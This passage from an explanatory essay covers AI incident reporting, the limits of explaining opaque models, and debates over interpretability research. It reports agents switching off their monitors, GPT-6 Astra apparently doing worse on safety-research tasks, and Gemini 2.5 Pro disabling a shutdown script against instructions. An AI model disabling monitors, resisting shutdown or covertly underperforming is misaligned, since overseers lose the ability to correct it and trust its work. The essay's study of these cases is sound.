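The lawsuit may discourage the kind of report the critics want. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, and a company that sees its admissions quoted in court will probably let its lawyers shorten its next report. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. AI developers could likewise report near misses in confidence to a body that can't fine them, and still report serious harm to a regulator that can. The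 public wouldn't see the confidential reports, so users would still need an account they can read.

### What a public account should contain

A useful account separates what the company has observed from what it believes. The table continues the example of the assistant with the wrong refund period. All its figures are invented.

| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| What happened | From 2 to 9 March, our assistant told customers they had 60 days to return goods. They have 30. |
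| How often | It gave the wrong period in 4,150 of the 4,600 replies that mentioned one. A program counted them, and staff checked 200 by hand. |
| What is established | The assistant received an outdated returns policy. We reran one conversation 20 times with that policy and 20 times without it. It gave the wrong period 18 times with the policy and twice without. |
| What we infer | The outdated policy caused most of the wrong replies. We have rerun only one conversation, so this could be wrong. |
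| What we don't know | Why two replies were wrong without the policy, and how many customers missed the real deadline. |
| What changed | We replaced the policy on 9 March. Since then, 12 of 4,400 replies have been wrong. We will accept returns for 60 days from anyone who received a wrong answer. |
| Who checked | Our support manager checked the counts. Nobody outside the company has seen the logs. |

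The goblin and Claude Code post-mortems already gave rates or dates of this kind. Companies more often leave out what they don't know and who checked their findings. Admitting that nobody outside the company checked them is embarrassing, but it helps readers judge how much to rely on the rest. A company might also state the rule that the system broke, as the Foretellix blog recommends. In this case, that rule is the 30-day policy.

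Outside checks may become more common. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Readers would still need to know what each firm examined and whether OpenAI could stop it from publishing.

### Rewriting a finding in plain language

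In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on programming tasks when researchers framed them as safety research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme, compared with about 16% on otherwise matched tasks framed as work on AI capabilities. When researchers told it to be careful, the gap grew by half. In most of the real sessions that had prompted the test, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence of a strategy and suggested a simpler explanation, that the model treats the tasks as dubious but doesn't openly refuse them. These details come from thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

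A journalist might shorten this to "AI secretly sabotages safety research", which adds a motive that nobody has established. A company might prefer "we found a small difference in test scores", which hides that the model completed more than a third less of the work. A version for the public could read:

> We gave GPT-6 Astra programming tasks that differed only in their stated purpose, which was either research to make AI safer or research to make AI more capable. We marked the results against a list the model couldn't see. It completed about 10% of the items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others. We don't know why. One of our researchers thinks the model may treat the safety tasks as suspicious and do them badly instead of refusing. We have no evidence that it was trying to hold back safety research, but we haven't ruled that out. The test doesn't measure how often this happens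 in everyday use.

This version is longer than the original finding because it adds warnings that a non-expert couldn't supply. It avoids "underperformed", which could suggest a choice, and "bias", which readers might take to mean a political opinion. It also includes "we haven't ruled that out", because many readers would otherwise take "no evidence" to mean that OpenAI had disproved the suspicion.

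The company should also report how many items it marked. If there were only 100 under each description, a result of 10% against 16% could easily be chance. With 2,000 independent items under each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the reason for the gap would be just as uncertain.

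## How far an opaque system can be explained

More experiments may reveal why GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research, but for other behaviour they won't produce a usable explanation. Someone who says "we can't explain it" may mean that nobody has found the cause yet, that a computer has recorded every step of the cause but the record is far too long for a person to follow, or that several different explanations fit the evidence equally well.

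### When nobody has found the cause

OpenAI was in this position with the agents that switched off their monitors. An experiment could show which of its two explanations is right, as long as the company keeps the model version and the logs. If it deletes them, the cause may never be known, even if it was only one badly worded instruction.

Insiders could sometimes find a cause that outsiders can't. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used an air quality model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while several other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Cynthia Rudin writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the public will never find out what went wrong. But BreezoMeter's engineers could presumably have looked at the inputs behind that rating. This is the secrecy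 that Burrell described, and disclosure would remove it.

### When the full answer is too long

When a model is too complicated to follow, engineers often train a simple model to copy its decisions, then present the simple model's reasoning as the explanation.

Suppose a lender's opaque model makes a million decisions, and a short formula used to explain it reaches the same decision in 90% of them. In the other 100,000 cases, the explanation is for a decision the model did not make. At 99% agreement, there would still be 10,000 such cases.

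The errors may also be concentrated among the people who most need an explanation. If the lender refuses 200,000 of the million applicants and half of the 100,000 disagreements are among them, the stand-in would have approved 50,000 of those refused, so a quarter of them would get an explanation of an approval, though they were refused.

The lender can at least find these cases by running both models and comparing the results. It's much harder to find the cases in which both models refuse an applicant for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores. The formula used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all.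 Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a stand-in can copy the scores fairly well by using an input that the original never had. (ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones, and that finding doesn't depend on the formula.)

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" for some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. This is persuasive for explanations of a whole model but too strong for narrower statements. "We would have approved this application if it had shown no missed payments" can be exactly true of a model with 300 inputs, and the lender can check it by running the altered application through the model. When a full explanation would be too long, an investigator can often still give a short, true answer to a narrower question.

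### When several explanations fit

Suppose a lender's program reads two documents and flags an application if exactly one of them lists a job for the applicant. Programmers call this rule XOR. One program might check that at least one document lists a job and that they don't both list one. Another might check whether only the first document lists a job, and then whether only the second does. Both programs give the same result in all four possible cases, so nobody could tell from the flags alone which one the lender uses.

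Looking inside a network may not settle which method it uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three nodes each, to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in two ways.

Researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they worked out which simple logical steps its nodes could be performing. The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

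The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and searching for places in the network where each could be running. A match counted only if changing a step in the method had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding nodes. Both methods passed this test, with 159 perfect matches in total.

The researchers also trained many more networks of different sizes, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two nodes per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five.

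These networks are very different from a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on several rules at once, which suggests that fewer explanations fit more complex behaviour. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s. Counting every explanation of a language model this way is impractical, so it isn't known how large the problem is there.

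Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same system. Someone who only wants to predict or control the system could accept any explanation that works for that purpose. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but predict the same results.

A maintainer can often take the same view, but two explanations that have agreed so far may require different repairs. One of the lender's programs checks for two yeses, and if an engineer deletes that check, the program will start flagging applicants with a yes on both documents. The other program has no such check. The maintainer should look for a change whose effect the two explanations predict differently, and try it. If she can't find one, she should report both explanations.

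### The case for simpler models

Rudin thinks organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones. She rejects the common assumption that this would make the decisions less accurate, at least for data that come as meaningful facts such as age or income.

COMPAS can use more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model that fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On the Broward County data, the model's rates of false alarms and missed cases are similar to those of COMPAS.

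Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the most accurate models were simple. On a fixed set of data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more from being able to read the models, because this revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

A long list of inputs also gives staff more chances to make a typing error. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

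Matching COMPAS doesn't show that simple models can match the best opaque ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her better evidence is that interpretable models predict re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning methods do. She also says she has never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a black box. She has worked on many applications, so this is some evidence, but other fields may differ.

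She also has a theoretical reason for optimism. When many different models fit the data about equally well, there's a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. Having many possible accounts is a problem for someone explaining a finished network, but it can therefore help someone who is still choosing a model.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That would be nearly impossible to prove, and according to the paper, deployers could then rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions. Rudin's milder proposal, which seems more workable, would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the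 same task.

A regulator or customer could compare the black box with a simple model to see how much more accurate the black box is. If the simple model's accuracy is one percentage point lower, it makes 10,000 more mistakes in a million decisions. A lender might accept this because applicants can find and correct more of the simple model's mistakes, but a hospital looking for tumours might not accept it.

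### Where language models differ

Nobody has an interpretable model that can summarise a contract or answer customers' questions as well as a language model can. Rudin doesn't dispute this. In a survey of explainability, she, Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but say that no known form of language model is interpretable by design. Methods applied after training are often the only tools available. Rudin's argument therefore holds for decisions based on a table of facts, such as most loan decisions, while the reply to it holds for work with free text.

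A company that needs a language model for one task may not need it for the next. A bank might use one to read payslips and bank statements, then decide on the loan with a formula that anyone can read. The applicant can check the income and missed payments that the model extracted, even though nobody can explain how it read the payslip. This no longer works if the bank also uses the model to rate the applicant's "reliability" and adds that rating to the formula. People could still read the formula, but they couldn't find out why the applicant got that rating.

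### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people ask too much of AI when they insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies moods. They use both drugs because they have been shown to work. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so London puts more trust in careful tests of a treatment's results than in an explanation of how it works. He would judge an AI system by its accuracy and reliability in a particular use.

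A trial of heart drugs supports him. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors were convinced that drugs that suppress the irregular beats would help, and prescribed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that two of these drugs were killing patients. Of the 755 patients given one of the two, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

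The argument is a good answer to anyone who would accept an explanation instead of a test. But doctors can apply a trial's results to future patients only if the drug stays the same and the patients are similar. Aspirin will be the same molecule next year, but Claude Code got worse three times in about six weeks, with little warning from Anthropic's tests. The problem is worse for loans, because a lender may need two years to see whether borrowers repay. If it updates its model every three months, it will have replaced the model eight times by the time it has results for the first version.

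A network that performs well in one setting can also do worse in another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published tests of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it ranked the sick patient higher about 93% of the time on new images from the hospital systems that had supplied its training data, but about 82% of the time at another hospital. Rudin notes that the network had been using the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help the network predict illness at one hospital but mislead it at another.

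A model can even pass a test because the test data contain the same misleading pattern it learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes such a case. A model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Researchers noticed this rule because they could read it. The pattern was real, because the hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care and fewer of them died. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

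London could reply that a proper trial would also reveal the danger, because it would measure what happened to patients after doctors started using the model. It would, but some patients might be harmed first, and reading the rule revealed the danger without harming anyone.

His argument still holds in these cases if the developer tests each version where people will use it, measures what happens to them, and keeps monitoring afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve in advance a plan for future changes to a medical AI device, including the tests each change must pass. This approach suits a device updated a few times a year better than a chatbot whose system prompt changes every week.

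A trial can show how well a loan model does on average, but not whether the lender made a mistake in refusing a particular applicant. That applicant still needs to know which facts to check, and may have a legal right to the reasons for the refusal.

### The hope of understanding models from the inside

If researchers could read a network directly, Rudin's and London's proposals would matter much less. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years, researchers would be able to diagnose even very advanced AI with something like an MRI scan. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found only 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while he thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts. He worried that very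 powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind fills about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth of that. If such a short explanation captured everything the model did, the model could probably have been much smaller. A summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

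Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the task's format changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

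Their point about size is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is a weaker argument against Amodei's goal for 2027, because a tool could detect deception without summarising everything else the model does. The patterns they prefer to study are also inside the network, so they disagree with Amodei mainly about which level to study.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then moved some way towards the sceptics' view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" but doesn't rule it out. The team now starts with a practical problem, chooses a test to measure its progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

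Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they never had to examine its activations.

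Some researchers think the team has given up too much. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could never have planned their discoveries around a payoff within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be right, and want part of the field to continue open-ended research.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reopened the argument on 15 October 2026 with an essay claiming that neural networks are much easier to read than people thought. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. Only about 2% of neurons had counted as readable in his 2023 project at OpenAI.

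Those two figures come from different models, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating them as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives figures for a single older model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023, and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points, but Nanda thinks the essay defines "one meaning" too loosely.

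Nanda also worries that a neuron with a clear function could do something unexpected in combination with others. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and frontier models have millions of neurons. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about his findings but describes the field as "very far from being solved".

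Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less.

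So far, the sceptics have been right that complete understanding was not close. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also called the returns from this research "roughly nonexistent", which no longer seems fair, since Anthropic's team now helps investigate real incidents. Amodei's goal for 2027 remains open, and it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met it, because nobody can work out what share of a model's problems a tool detects without knowing how many there are. Exercises with planted faults, like the hidden objective that Marks's teams searched for, can give a partial answer.

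### What to do without an explanation

A practitioner who has to decide about a system this year can't wait for that research. The first thing to try is a simpler model, because it can remove the problem. With one, the lender can give applicants the real reason for a decision, and its staff can see when a rule makes no sense. The simpler model takes staff time to build and may be less accurate, but the lender won't know how much less until it has built the model and tested both on the same cases.

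If the opaque model is better, the lender can narrow its use. It could run the simple formula alongside the model and decide automatically only when the two agree. Staff would decide the 100,000 cases in a million where they disagree. At ten minutes each, those cases would take about 17,000 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time employees. The formula would have refused every applicant who was refused automatically, so the lender could truthfully give the formula's reasons, as long as the letter also said that a second model had to agree. Similarly, a hospital could use the X-ray network only with the machines and kinds of patient on which it has been tested.

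Testing and appeal make most sense when no simpler model can do the job and the organisation can undo its mistakes. For example, if a shop's assistant gives the wrong refund period, the shop can honour whichever period is longer. Tests show how often the assistant is wrong, and appeals let the shop correct individual cases.

Appeals only catch mistakes that people complain about. Suppose 2,000 of a lender's 200,000 refusals are wrong and 5% of those applicants appeal. Even a perfect appeal process would correct only 100 mistakes. The lender should therefore also have staff review a random sample of refusals. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 wrong ones, enough to roughly estimate the share of refusals that are wrong. The reviewers need each applicant's documents and the authority to overrule the model.

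The case for not deploying a system is strongest when a mistake would cause serious, irreversible harm, or when tests can't cover the conditions the system will operate in. The law may also determine whether a system can be deployed, as the US rules on refusal notices do for lenders.

A fair assessment compares an opaque system with whatever would be used instead. That is often a person, and people can't fully explain their decisions either. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. If a hospital's doctors miss 12 of every 100 tumours and the opaque system misses 8 in a trial at the same hospital, not using the system means missing 4 more tumours in every 100. A hospital that has only the manufacturer's figures from elsewhere should run its own trial before deciding.
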